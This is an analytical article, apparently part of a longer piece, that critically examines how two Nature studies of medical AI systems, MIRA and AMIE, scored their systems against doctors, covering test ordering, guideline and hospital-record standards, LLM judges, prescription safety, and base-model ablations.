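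Leaving out the 43 shared appendicitis cases barely changes MIRA's lead, which shrinks from 9.6 points to 9.3. MIRA's accuracy falls from 87.8% to 85.8%, and the specialists' from 78.1% to 76.5%. If pancreatitis is left out as well, MIRA is right in 84.1% of the remaining cases and the specialists in 76.1%, a lead of 8 points. A lead that large would still arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Leaving out pneumonia and urinary tract infections instead reduces the lead slightly more, to 7.5 points.

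The two hard diseases are common in real emergency departments. Kather's team told the referees that urinary tract infections led to about 1.66 million emergency visits in the United States in 2022 and pneumonia to about 1.2 million, compared with about half a million for gallstone disease. Among such patients, MIRA's accuracy would be closer to 76% than to 88%, but its lead over the specialists would probably be wider than 10 points, which is almost the reverse of Levi's headline.

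The results for single diseases rest on too few cases to be reliable. In pneumonia, only MIRA was right in eight cases and only the specialist in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MIRA's lead over the specialists is not statistically significant in any single disease after correction for testing eight diseases. The data contradict the claim that MIRA's lead depends on obvious diagnoses, but they do not establish that MIRA is especially good at pneumonia.

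MIRA and the specialists each correctly diagnosed 18 of the 21 patients with pancreatic cancer, and each was right in three cases that the other missed. MIRA correctly diagnosed one more patient than the mixed-seniority group did. These results don't support the Financial Times's claim that pancreatic cancer, like pneumonia, was a disease in which MIRA outperformed physicians. The Decoder made the same claim.

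MIRA also had some help with these patients. Kather's team summarised their reports from other hospitals and gave MIRA an extra patient-history tool to read them. For the pancreatic cancer cases only, the team added a line to MIRA's instructions telling it to check for information from previous visits or outside sources. The line is a useful reminder in the cases where outside reports matter most, although it does not name the disease.

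### Blood tests and scans

Xing's other objection was that MIRA ordered "roughly twice as many blood tests" as the doctors, which could explain its higher accuracy. Kather's final tables compare the tests MIRA and the doctors ordered with those the hospital had run. The figures below are medians per patient, and the extra tests are given relative to the number in the hospital record.

| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-seniority group |
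|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded blood tests that were ordered | 50% | 29% | 33% |
| Extra blood tests | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Recorded scans that were missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra scans | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first two rows added together suggest that MIRA ordered about 1.7 times as many blood tests as the specialists and 1.5 times as many as the mixed-seniority group, so "roughly twice" is somewhat too high. The hospital had run about 36 blood tests per patient on the first day, and the specialists typically missed seven more of these than MIRA did.

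These are counts of single measurements, such as sodium or haemoglobin. Hospital doctors usually order them in panels, which return a dozen or more values from one click. Kather's team left panels out to make every choice explicit, so the doctors had to select from about 250 separate tests. The team argues that seven more measurements amount to a slightly broader basic panel, and that MIRA still ordered only half of what the hospital had run. Both points are fair, but the design probably also widened the difference, because doctors had to tick a box for each test while a language model can easily generate a long list.

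MIRA's developers also encouraged it to request long lists of tests. In the prompt for its planning step, printed in Kather's supplement, they asked for "a comprehensive list of lab values", including those that emergency departments take on admission. They added that not every blood value is necessary if a decision is already possible, but in their examples they asked for all the values a hospital would normally take. MIRA's heavy use of blood tests is therefore partly its developers' choice, and a different prompt might reduce it.

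The pattern was the opposite for scans. The typical specialist ordered one extra scan for every scan in the record, and the typical MIRA run ordered none. MIRA ordered fewer extra scans in 130 of the 311 cases, and the specialist ordered fewer in 22. But the specialist missed fewer of the scans the hospital had done in 46 cases, and MIRA missed fewer in 22. The specialists seem to have ordered scans more freely in general, and so ordered more of the recorded scans as well as more extra ones.

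### The Tversky distance

Counting only the recorded tests that a doctor or MIRA ordered would reward anyone who orders everything. Kather's team therefore also used a measure based on the Tversky index, which compares two sets and can treat the two kinds of mismatch differently. In its standard form, the distance is

D = 1 − m / (m + αu + βe)

where m is the number of recorded tests that someone ordered, u the number of recorded tests left out, and e the number of extra tests. The weights α and β set the penalty for omissions and for extras. A distance of 0 means that the orders match the record exactly, and 1 means that they have nothing in common with it. When the team applied the measure to surgical and other procedures, it told the referees that it penalised extras twice as heavily as omissions.

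Suppose the record contains four tests, with α set to 1 and β to 2. A doctor who orders three of them and nothing else has a distance of 1 − 3/(3 + 1), or 0.25. A doctor who orders all four plus three others has a distance of 1 − 4/(4 + 6), or 0.6, which is a much worse score.

With the same weights, the median blood-test figures put MIRA about 0.6 from the record and the specialists about 0.75. MIRA stays closer even with a double penalty for extra tests because it left out far fewer of the recorded ones. This calculation uses medians rather than individual patients, but it shows why a heavier penalty for extras need not hurt MIRA much.

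The distance counts a test as extra only if the hospital did not run it, but Kather's team acknowledges that some recorded blood tests reflect routine panels and were not relevant to every patient. A doctor therefore loses points for sensibly leaving out a routine test that MIRA gains points for ordering. The distance measures how closely someone's orders resemble one American hospital's habits, and is a much poorer measure of whether the tests were worth doing.

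### Cost and incidental findings

In the review file of Kather's paper, Referee 2 found the measure interesting in the first round but objected in the second that it did not penalise MIRA enough. The referee wrote that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive", and that more testing leads in practice to higher costs, incidental findings and harm from unnecessary follow-up.

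Kather's team replied that the extra tests were cheap blood tests, while the serious costs and harms come from imaging. An extra CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and often to contrast dye, and may reveal something harmless that then needs investigation. An extra electrolyte value usually comes from blood the hospital has already drawn. The team added that some of the extra tests make treatment safer, since kidney function, for example, determines the right dose of many drugs. It also reported that MIRA never ordered two CT scans of the same body region for one patient.

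The final tables support the main part of this reply, and Referee 2 accepted it. If either side ordered too many scans, the doctors did. The pattern for procedures was similar in at least one disease, cholecystitis, where 93% of the procedures MIRA requested matched the record, compared with 65% for the specialists.

The comparison of scans counts orders without weighing them by cost or radiation. MIRA's planning instructions also call for the most accurate imaging, with the example that a chest CT is more accurate than a chest X-ray. A system that orders fewer scans but tends to choose CT might not save money or reduce radiation.

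Cheap blood tests can also create extra work, because somebody has to decide whether each abnormal value needs attention. The team did not include that work in its argument about low cost. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that about one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. MIRA ordered roughly nine more blood tests per patient than the specialists, and nine independent tests on a healthy person would produce at least one abnormal result more than a third of the time. Blood values are not independent and these patients were ill, so this is only a rough guide.

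Referee 2 had hoped for experiments to analyse and improve how MIRA orders tests. The team instead proposed an "economic steward" for future work, a second agent that would track costs and could veto tests of little value. The idea comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that, according to Kather's team, cut testing costs by about 20% compared with physicians while improving accuracy. That result suggests an AI system can be accurate while spending less on tests, but it doesn't show whether MIRA would keep its lead over doctors if its spending on tests were limited.

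### Whether extra tests explain the lead

The comparison was fair in that choosing tests is part of making a diagnosis, and the doctors could have ordered every test that MIRA did. But tests cost nothing in the simulation, while the doctors were used to hospitals where tests cost money, and MIRA had instructions to be thorough. Xing reasonably called this "not quite a level comparison", and some of MIRA's lead may well come from ordering tests more freely rather than from better judgement.

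Pancreatitis is the most likely example. MIRA ordered more of the recorded blood tests than the specialist in 38 of the 42 cases, and the specialist ordered more in only one. The diagnosis depends heavily on lipase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. The team included only pancreatitis cases in which the hospital had measured it. A doctor who did not think of the pancreas and ordered only a few tests would have missed the lipase result, whereas a long routine list might include it by luck. This could also explain much of the larger gap between MIRA and the mixed-seniority group in this disease.

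The other diseases fit the explanation less well. MIRA's advantage in blood tests was smallest in urinary tract infections, where it ordered more of the recorded tests in 29 cases and the specialists ordered more in 14, yet its diagnostic lead was 16 points. MIRA and the specialists were also almost level on microbiology tests such as urine cultures. In pancreatic cancer, MIRA ordered more of the recorded blood tests in 18 of 21 cases but had no diagnostic lead. Across the eight diseases in Kather's tables, the size of MIRA's advantage in blood tests was almost unrelated to the size of its diagnostic lead (rank correlation about 0.14). Eight diseases are too few to rule out a link, but a strong one should be visible.

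The mixed-seniority group ordered slightly more of the recorded blood tests than the specialists but made fewer correct diagnoses, so knowing how to use the results evidently mattered more than having a few more of them. The specialists also obtained more of the recorded scans than MIRA did, and scans are often decisive in appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.

Extra blood tests therefore probably explain part of MIRA's lead, most plausibly in pancreatitis, but not most of it. Rerunning MIRA on the 311 cases with only the results the specialist had requested for each patient would test this directly. If its accuracy stayed near 88%, the lead would reflect better reasoning from the same evidence. If it fell towards 78%, Xing would be right, and a doctor with a longer standard list of blood tests might do as well as MIRA.

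## Scoring the systems against guidelines and hospital records

The two studies used different standards to score the systems. Google's team asked specialists to rate AMIE's plans, partly on how closely they followed clinical guidelines. Kather's team compared most of MIRA's decisions with the records of one American hospital, and its new treatments with guidelines. In comments for the Science Media Centre, Julie Jacko objected to both standards, for different reasons.

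Jacko called the comparison between AMIE and doctors "somewhat asymmetric". Google designed AMIE to retrieve guidelines and base its plans on them, then tested it largely on agreement with guidelines. Doctors can depart from a guideline when they think a patient needs something else. Jacko also argued that several key measures in the MIRA study reward the system for repeating what the hospital's doctors did, which was not necessarily the best care. Some of the measures also favour whoever orders more tests or procedures, which doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

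The Financial Times applied one of Jacko's comments on AMIE to both systems, and The Decoder quotes Jacko on "the study" without saying which one. The difference between the systems matters here because MIRA has no tool for searching guidelines, and most of its scores do not depend on guidelines.

### How specialists rated AMIE's plans

Jacko and Xing both praised the AMIE study for being randomised and blinded. The specialists did not know who had written each plan, so they could not simply favour doctors or AI. But they could see how long and detailed each plan was, and may sometimes have guessed whether a doctor or the AI had written it.

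At the first visit, the specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' in 72%. The Decoder reports these figures without a margin of error. If each of the 100 scenarios counts once for each side, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gap runs from 13 to 33 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also depends less on individual doctors than MIRA's does, because AMIE was compared with 21 doctors and MIRA with four specialists. If the 21 doctors shared the scenarios evenly, each handled about five.

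In a summary for Google, Schaekermann was more modest and claimed a lead for AMIE only in precision and agreement with guidelines. The 95% and 72% figures come from one question about one of several visits, and the gap was presumably smaller elsewhere. The Decoder also reports that both the specialists and the patient actors preferred AMIE more often than they preferred the doctors.

Jacko noted that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans "rather than clear differences in clinical correctness". Precision and correctness are separate, since a plan to "run some blood tests" may be correct but vague, and a plan that names every test, drug and dose may be for the wrong disease. Precision is useful because a pharmacist can't dispense a drug without a dose. But it partly reflects how much someone writes down, and a doctor typing in a chat window may write less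 than a language model. AMIE's published sample plan is very detailed but has the gaps that Google's team acknowledges.

The first-visit ratings are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because "appropriate" is closer in meaning to "correct" than to "precise". But a plan's completeness may have affected its rating too. A specialist reading a short plan can't tell whether the doctor decided against a missing test or just didn't type it, and may mark the plan down either way.

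Google's team also chose AMIE's design partly for the qualities on which it later beat the doctors. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the team tried several designs on its practice scenarios and had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare each plan with a reference plan on nine criteria. One criterion was agreement with guidelines, two were the level of detail in tests and treatments, and the others included safety, follow-up and overall quality of care. Gemini rated the generated plans better than the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the design. The team acknowledges that such automated judges tend to favour long answers and text written by similar models.

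The team used these scores only to choose between designs, so the bias did not directly affect the specialists' ratings. But it probably pushed AMIE towards long, detailed plans close to the guidelines, and the specialists then scored the plans on precision and agreement with guidelines.

Agreement with guidelines still has value despite Jacko's argument, because guidelines summarise more evidence than any doctor can remember. The doctors in the study could look them up too, but AMIE can read far more of them during a visit, which is a real advantage. The asymmetry matters most when a good doctor would knowingly depart from a guideline. Google's team based its scenarios on British guidelines, so such cases were probably rare.

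Alfonso Valencia questioned guideline agreement as a standard, telling the Science Media Centre that AMIE's orthodoxy "may or may not be beneficial" in practice, where doctors have to adapt to the patient. Many guidelines cover a single disease, so a patient with three diseases may need a compromise between three guidelines. A frail patient may also reasonably refuse a recommended treatment. A low score for guideline agreement does not show whether the doctor had a good reason to depart from the guideline or did not know it. Google's team could test Valencia's doubt by adding scenarios in which specialists agree beforehand that the standard recommendation is wrong for the patient.

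### What the hospital records can show

Jacko's objection to MIRA's scoring applies to diagnoses, tests, procedures and the drugs patients took at home, all of which the team compared with hospital records, but not to new treatments, which the team scored against current guidelines.

Referee 3 had raised much the same objection during peer review. The referee thought the patients had probably received good care at an academic hospital, but asked how it compared with guidelines. Kather's team checked and found that the hospital had generally followed the guidelines on painkillers and intravenous fluids, but less often on antibiotics. Some of the records date from 2008 and most of the guidelines from 2019 or later, so many of the differences may reflect changes in practice. The team gave this as a reason for not scoring new treatments against the records, so it agrees with Jacko on this point.

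The recorded diagnoses seem more reliable. One board-certified physician with emergency experience reviewed 90 of the shared cases, using information from the start of the hospital stay, and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all of them. Referee 1 had asked for a panel of emergency physicians who would reach their own consensus. The perfect agreement is less surprising because the team had already excluded cases without enough evidence for the diagnosis, but it still suggests that the recorded diagnoses are rarely wrong.

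Procedures are a much weaker standard, and a low score does not mean much, because few emergency doctors would try to plan all of a cancer patient's later procedures at the first visit. The hospital recorded 224 procedures for the shared patients, and Kather's tables show that MIRA requested 115 of them (51%), the board-certified group 82 (37%) and the mixed-seniority group 72 (32%). Almost a third of the recorded procedures belonged to the 21 patients with pancreatic cancer, and MIRA requested 21 of those 73.

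In appendicitis, MIRA requested all 37 recorded procedures and the specialists requested 27. If all 37 were appendectomies, a rule to operate on every patient with appendicitis would also have requested all of them. Because 37 of the 43 patients had a recorded procedure, about 86% of the rule's requests would have matched the record, compared with 88% of MIRA's. These results therefore do not show whether MIRA can judge which patients could do without surgery.

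The specialists may also have left the decision to a surgeon. Referee 3, who is a surgeon, was sceptical of letting an AI agent order operations but welcomed help with the paperwork. Kather's team agreed that MIRA would be more useful alerting the surgeon on call than requesting a particular operation. An emergency doctor in the study who alerted the surgeon instead of requesting an operation would have received no credit.

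### The drugs patients take at home

The largest gap between MIRA and the doctors was in home medication. When a patient enters hospital, someone has to list the drugs they already take and decide which to continue. In the first draft of the study, MIRA recorded 94.6% of the drugs on the hospital's lists and the six doctors recorded 5.1%.

In the review file for Kather's paper, Referee 1 objected that the team had counted only drugs entered one by one. A doctor who wrote "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, scored zero. MIRA's developers, however, had told it to list every drug and never to write anything like "Request all pre-existing medication". The referee concluded that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence".

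Kather's team replied that it had asked the doctors to prescribe the drugs rather than defer the task. But it accepted that the shorthand is common and efficient, and gave doctors full credit for using it in the final analysis.

| Share of home drugs recorded | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-seniority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only drugs entered by name | 95.2% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| With credit for "continue home meds" | – | 12.5% | 18.1% |
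| 95% confidence interval for the last available figure | 92.6–97.4% | 7.6–18.2% | 12.0–24.6% |

Giving credit for the shorthand hardly narrowed the gap, so the shorthand was not its main cause. Most of the time the doctors recorded nothing about the drugs patients took at home. The four specialists named only 15 of the nearly 1,400 drugs on the lists.

MIRA's recall was 95.2% when all drugs were pooled, but 72.8% when averaged by patient. Its precision was lower by a similar amount, at 74.0% instead of 99.6%, so the averages probably count patients who took no drugs as zero.

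Kather's team writes that the results "should not be seen as a proof of clinical superiority". It sees the task as a test of complete paperwork and attributes the doctors' low scores to how emergency departments work. Emergency doctors treat the urgent problem first and often leave the drug list to a nurse, a pharmacist or the ward team. The team cites one study in which compiling a full medication history took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency doctors spent about two minutes per hour on the task.

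The scores support this explanation. The specialists recorded fewer home drugs than the mixed-seniority group but made more correct diagnoses, so this score evidently does not measure clinical skill. About 99% of the home drugs the doctors did record matched the list when shorthand was given credit.

The task was also unusually easy for MIRA. The simulated patient had the same medication list that the team used for scoring, and had to treat it as accurate even if the original notes included a warning that it might not be. Referee 2 described the task as information extraction. Real patients forget the names and doses of their medications, so clinicians also have to find out what they actually take.

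MIRA matched the drug, dose, timing, frequency and route for 88.0% of the home drugs. Kather's team points out that a mismatch is not necessarily an error, because the record sometimes lacked a dose and MIRA had to propose one. But in a hospital, proposing a dose would mean guessing what the patient regularly takes. In the team's published example, the text of one order reads "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", but its structured fields specify 6 mg once a day. If hospital software used only those fields, the patient would get 6 mg a day instead of 14.

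The team suggests that MIRA could draft the drug list for a clinician to check. The results support that use much better than the claim that MIRA is the better doctor. Referee 3 also considered drug lists one of the most useful applications, because doctors find the work tedious.

### Treatment guidelines

To score new treatments, Kather's team used guideline summaries for seven diseases and had a language model check whether each prescription list followed them. The team compared MIRA with the specialists on the 210 patients with these diseases whom both had diagnosed correctly, so wrong diagnoses did not affect the comparison. On average, MIRA followed 81% of the recommendations per patient and the specialists followed 46%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 41 percentage points.

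The team's tables list the results by disease and type of treatment. Adding them up by treatment shows where MIRA's lead comes from.

| Treatment | Decisions scored | MIRA followed the guideline | Specialists followed the guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 187 | 161 | 62 | 99 |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 136 | 106 | 30 |
| Intravenous fluids | 66 | 49 | 31 | 18 |
| Nutrition | 32 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
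| Blood thinners | 38 | 37 | 33 | 4 |
| All | 495 | 403 | 246 | 157 |

Painkillers account for almost two thirds of the lead. For appendicitis, cholecystitis and pneumonia, the painkiller standard in the team's summaries is just the word "Analgetics", so almost any painkiller would count. MIRA met it in 35 of 38 appendicitis cases and the specialists in nine. Experienced specialists are unlikely to leave most of their appendicitis patients in pain, so they probably expected the ward or surgical team to order the drugs. But the language model doing the scoring had instructions to assume that a patient received only what was on the list. MIRA's planning instructions, by contrast, mention both painkillers and antibiotics.

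Antibiotics are a better test of medical knowledge, because the choice of drug matters. In cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, the specialists followed the guideline in 88 of 99 cases and MIRA followed it in 85. In pancreatitis, prescribing no antibiotic could be the right decision, and the team gave credit for that.

MIRA's lead in antibiotics comes mainly from appendicitis and urinary tract infections. The appendicitis guideline recommends one dose shortly before surgery, which an emergency doctor might leave to the surgical team. That is a less likely explanation for urinary tract infections, where antibiotics are the main treatment. MIRA followed the guideline in 18 of those 23 cases, and the specialists in five. The guideline used for these infections was a teaching review in an American kidney journal, and some of the German specialists may have followed different recommendations.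 Even so, the urinary tract result is probably the strongest sign in the guideline data that MIRA sometimes chose better treatments than the specialists.

For pulmonary embolism, the essential treatment is a blood thinner. MIRA prescribed one in line with the guideline in 37 of 38 cases, and the specialists did so in 33. This difference could be due to chance. Overall, the guideline scores show that MIRA entered more complete orders, but they are much weaker evidence that it was better at choosing drugs.

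### Language models as judges

Referee 1 also questioned the choice of judges. At least five of the automated judges in the first draft ran on GPT-4o, one of MIRA's base models, and might have given higher scores to answers written in GPT-4o's style. The team had checked only the diagnosis judge against a human. The referee asked the team either to have doctors rescore a sample of the other tasks or to use another company's model as the judge.

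Kather's team chose the doctors. It also pointed out that many scores did not involve a language model, because fixed rules were enough to match test names, drug names and doses. The final results of the checks are in Kather's supplement:

- The diagnosis judge agreed with a board-certified physician on 96.5% of the sampled answers.
- A reviewer confirmed 97.4% of 466 home-drug entries that a model had converted from free text.
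- A physician and the procedure judge classified all 17 matched procedures in the same way.
- The guideline judge agreed with a physician on 242 of 256 decisions, or 94.5%.

The guideline judge could be accurate overall and still favour one side. It was too lenient in eight decisions and too strict in six. In 54 matched pairs of decisions, its verdict differed from the physician's once on MIRA's prescriptions and three times on the doctors'. These samples are too small to rule out a slight bias. But even if the judge misjudged 5.5% of the decisions on each side, always in MIRA's favour, that would explain only about 11 points of MIRA's 32-point lead across all guideline decisions.

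The checks largely answer Referee 1's objection, because they show that the judges applied the team's standards much as a doctor would. They don't resolve Jacko's doubt about the standards themselves. A physician using the same rules would also have marked a specialist down for leaving painkillers to ward staff.

### The safety of MIRA's prescriptions

The first draft had no main measure of drug interactions or of dosing for patients with impaired kidney function. After Referee 1 objected, the team added a safety review. The Decoder reported that blinded specialists found no dangerous interactions, no wrong doses for patients with impaired kidney function and no risky painkiller prescriptions.

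In the first revision, one board-certified physician with access to the full patient data assessed MIRA's 468 prescriptions for 56 patients. Referee 2 considered 56 cases too few for an autonomous system. In the next round, the referee noted that Kather's team had extended the safety evaluation to the full cohort, which may be why The Decoder mentions several reviewers.

The extension matters because serious errors may be rare. If a reviewer finds no dangerous interactions in 56 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Finding none in all 574 would suggest a rate below about 0.5%.

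The physician who reviewed the 468 prescriptions found smaller faults. Kather's supplement lists 11 incorrect dose values, eight incorrect units and 15 incorrect routes, such as oral instead of intravenous. Each type of error affected at most about 3% of the prescriptions, and the review covered clarity as well as correctness, so not every fault was dangerous. But a reader of The Decoder's summary might assume that the reviewers found no dosing errors.

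MIRA also ordered some drugs twice. Duplicates made up 4.6% of its medication entries, compared with 6.8% for the board-certified group and 0.7% for the mixed-seniority group. MIRA listed far more drugs than the board-certified group, so it almost certainly ordered more duplicates in total.

The supplement describes three cases that the reviewer flagged. In one, MIRA prescribed the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice. In another, it correctly started two blood thinners together for a pulmonary embolism but did not state when to stop one of them. The third was the patient with diabetes and high potassium. MIRA ordered a single dose of insulin with glucose to lower the potassium, in addition to the patient's regular insulin. The treatment was reasonable, but MIRA did not document the purpose clearly enough, and a nurse could have misread the order.

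Hospital software can automatically flag many duplicates. Kather's team suggests using these warnings and having a clinician approve each order, and both seem necessary. The Decoder mentions that the team acknowledged MIRA's recommendations fell short of best practice for a few patients.

### Admission or discharge

The Decoder also wrote that MIRA "nailed the question" of who needed admission, because it missed no one who did. That result comes from the 80 extra cases the team wrote, which covered only pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The team chose these diseases because doctors have standard risk scores for them, CURB-65 and sPESI, to help decide which patients can safely go home. The team did not give MIRA the scores.

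| | Needed admission | Of these, admitted by MIRA | Could go home | Of these, admitted by MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |

The results for patients who could go home are more informative, because a system that admitted everyone would also have missed no one. MIRA correctly discharged 33 of these 42 patients (79%). For pulmonary embolism the figure was 70%, but Kather's team reports a wide 95% confidence interval, 43% to 94%, because the 40 cases are variants of only ten templates.

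Admitting a patient unnecessarily is usually the safer mistake, though it takes up a bed and exposes the patient to infections and other hospital risks. The team reports no doctors' results for these 80 cases, so it is unclear whether MIRA is more cautious than an emergency doctor would be.

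## Outdated base models and whether the results can be checked

AMIE used Gemini 1.5 Flash as its base model, and MIRA used GPT-4o and o1-preview. All three models were out of date when *Nature* published the studies. Dominic Oliver told the Science Media Centre that the teams did the work roughly two years before publication, and he attributed the delay to the pace of academic publishing.

Google's team said in the peer review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026), the AMIE study under its draft title, that it chose Gemini 1.5 Flash because it was the most advanced base model the team had at the time. The model could also take in two million tokens at once, 250 times as many as PaLM 2, the model behind the first AMIE. With PaLM 2, the Mx Agent could not have processed several books' worth of guidelines before writing a plan.

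Newer models might do better in the same tests. They might also do so well without the scaffolding that it no longer adds much. Google's team has published data on both possibilities.

### AMIE's scaffolding on a newer model

The AMIE study had its own three referees. In the first round of review, Referee 3 could not tell whether AMIE's skill came from the base model or from what Google had built around it, and called the amount of specialisation that medical AI needs "a major debate". The journal's editor asked for an experiment to separate the two contributions. Google's team responded with an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a system to see what each contributes.

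The team describes the experiment in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. It compared three models: plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, the version of it that Google had trained further for AMIE, and plain Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ran each model in four ways:

- with only a basic prompt;
- with "chain-of-reasoning", in which the Dialogue Agent updates its notes on the patient and calls the model several times before replying;
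- with the Mx Agent, which writes the management plans;
- with both.

Each of the 12 combinations went through all 100 scenarios of the main study, with three visits per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and rated the conversations and plans, with no people taking part. The table gives the percentage of the 300 visits that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated favourably. The first row averages all 25 criteria in the team's tables, and the other rows show some of those criteria individually.

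| | Plain Gemini 1.5 Flash | AMIE as tested on doctors' scenarios | Plain Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 criteria | 82.8 | 87.4 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| Asks about family history | 64.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Checks that the patient understands | 62.7 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| Names the probable diagnosis | 87.7 | 91.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Monitors the illness and adjusts care | 67.0 | 73.0 | 91.3 | 96.3 |
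| Appropriate management plan | 77.7 | 72.3 | 95.0 | 93.7 |

The Decoder concluded that the advantage of the specialised setup "almost vanished" on the newer model. The average scores support this, since chain-of-reasoning and the Mx Agent together raised plain Gemini 1.5 Flash by about six points but Gemini 2.5 Flash by only one. Plain Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat AMIE as tested on 24 of the 25 criteria. The exception was asking about medical history, which AMIE did in all 300 visits and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 299.

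But the newer model had little room to improve. The rating scale was also coarse, since on many criteria a middling grade such as "fair" counted as favourable. Across all 25 criteria, the two additions cut unfavourable ratings by 38% on the old model, from about 1,290 to 800, and by 31% on the new one, from about 250 to 180. By this measure the scaffolding was nearly as useful on the new model as on the old one, though there were far fewer faults left to correct.

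Management plans, which Google built the Mx Agent to improve, are an exception. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of visits with appropriate plans fell from 285 to 281 when the team added the scaffolding. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

The Decoder wrote that the specialised setup gave the older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, "the big performance boost the study describes". The setup did so for history-taking and several other parts of the conversation, but not for the overall plan, where AMIE as tested scored 72.3% and the model without the setup scored 77.7%. This gap could also be due to chance.

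Google's extra training seems to have made the model's management plans worse. With the same two additions, the model without that training produced appropriate plans in 79.0% of visits, compared with 72.3% for the trained model. Google's team acknowledges that the training made the model worse at management and at judging when a patient needs more urgent care. It suspects the trained model had become worse at following general instructions, which the agents depend on. The team kept the trained model because it took better histories and made more accurate diagnoses.

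The team also writes that the full arrangement did best "across the vast majority of auto-rated criteria and across backend models". But in its own tables for AMIE's trained model, the full arrangement came first or tied for first on only eight of the 25 criteria. The Mx Agent with a basic prompt averaged 88.6%, slightly above the full arrangement's 87.4%. The experiment therefore supports the main study's design less strongly than the team's summary implies.

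All these figures depend on an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated its own conversations as well as those of an older model. Such judges usually favour text like their own, which may have widened the gap between the two generations. The judge was also apparently stricter than the human specialists, who found 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, so its scores are useful for comparing versions of the system but not for comparing AMIE with the doctors.

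The experiment also left out every criterion about guidelines, because the team had not set up the judge to consult them. Agreement with guidelines was one of two areas in which Google claimed a clear lead over doctors. The Decoder may be right that a stronger model can reason in a structured way, cite guidelines and avoid inventing facts without help, but this experiment did not test the claim about guidelines. The team also did not give AMIE's extra medical training to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment moved only part of the specialised system to the new model.

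AMIE's referees saw the importance of the results before journalists did. Referee 3 complained that the revised manuscript hardly mentioned them and asked, "Is AMIE already supplanted simply by newer versions of the base LLM?" Referee 2, who signed the reports as Cheng-Kuang Wu, concluded that progress came mainly from better base models and that AMIE's additions brought diminishing returns. Wu thought this lessened AMIE's apparent contribution but was a useful finding. Referee 3 had no further objections after the next revision. According to The Decoder, the published paper acknowledges that AMIE adds less as the base model improves.

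### The medication test

Results on RxQA can be checked without an AI judge because its questions are multiple choice. It has 600 questions with four options each, half of them from US drug labels and half from the British National Formulary. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions, and the team kept only those that the model answered correctly with the drug label and incorrectly without it. A pharmacist then revised each question and chose the correct answer without knowing which one the model had chosen.

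The published sample question from RxQA describes a 68-year-old woman with a bee sting, swelling, dizziness and low blood pressure. It asks for the right dose and route of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine. Adrenaline, the standard first treatment for such a severe allergic reaction, is not among the options. At least in this example, RxQA tests knowledge of a drug label more than the ability to choose a treatment.

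AMIE answered 51.7% of the questions correctly without access to drug information and 65.3% when it could search it. The doctors scored 43.8% and 57.0%, respectively. Guessing would give 25%. With drug information available, AMIE led by 10 points on the questions that pharmacists rated harder (57.9% to 47.8%). It led by six points on the easier ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Referee 2 asked whether Gemini might write questions it was good at answering, which would help AMIE. Google's team replied that it had removed the questions the model could answer without the label, and that pharmacists had chosen the final answers. This is a good answer for the test from memory, where the selection worked against AMIE. But the team also kept only questions that Gemini could answer with the label, which probably helped AMIE in the open-book test. The pharmacists' revisions would have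 reduced this advantage but may not have removed it.

The team also tested newer general models at the editor's request. It could not test other companies' models on the British questions because of licence restrictions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with margins of error of about five or six points.

| | US questions, from memory | US questions, with drug information | British questions, from memory | British questions, with drug information |
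|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 48.3 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.0 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
| AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 | – | – |
| o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 | – | – |

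The pattern is the same as in the simulated consultations, but clearer. When the systems answered from memory, AMIE's additions to Gemini 1.5 Flash raised scores by 11 points on the US questions and eight on the British ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model, they raised scores by less than one point on either set. The gains on Gemini 1.5 Flash may be somewhat overstated, since the team had selected questions that the plain model got wrong from memory. But this selection cannot explain why the gains nearly disappeared on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't used to choose the questions.

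Wei Xing told the Science Media Centre that general models with no special clinical training had scored about as well as AMIE on one benchmark. Xing thinks this suggests that AMIE's edge may come more from general progress in AI than from the system around the model. The newer models had, if anything, advanced further than this comparison suggests. On the US questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.1% from memory, while the version of AMIE used in the main study scored 72.0% when it could search drug information.

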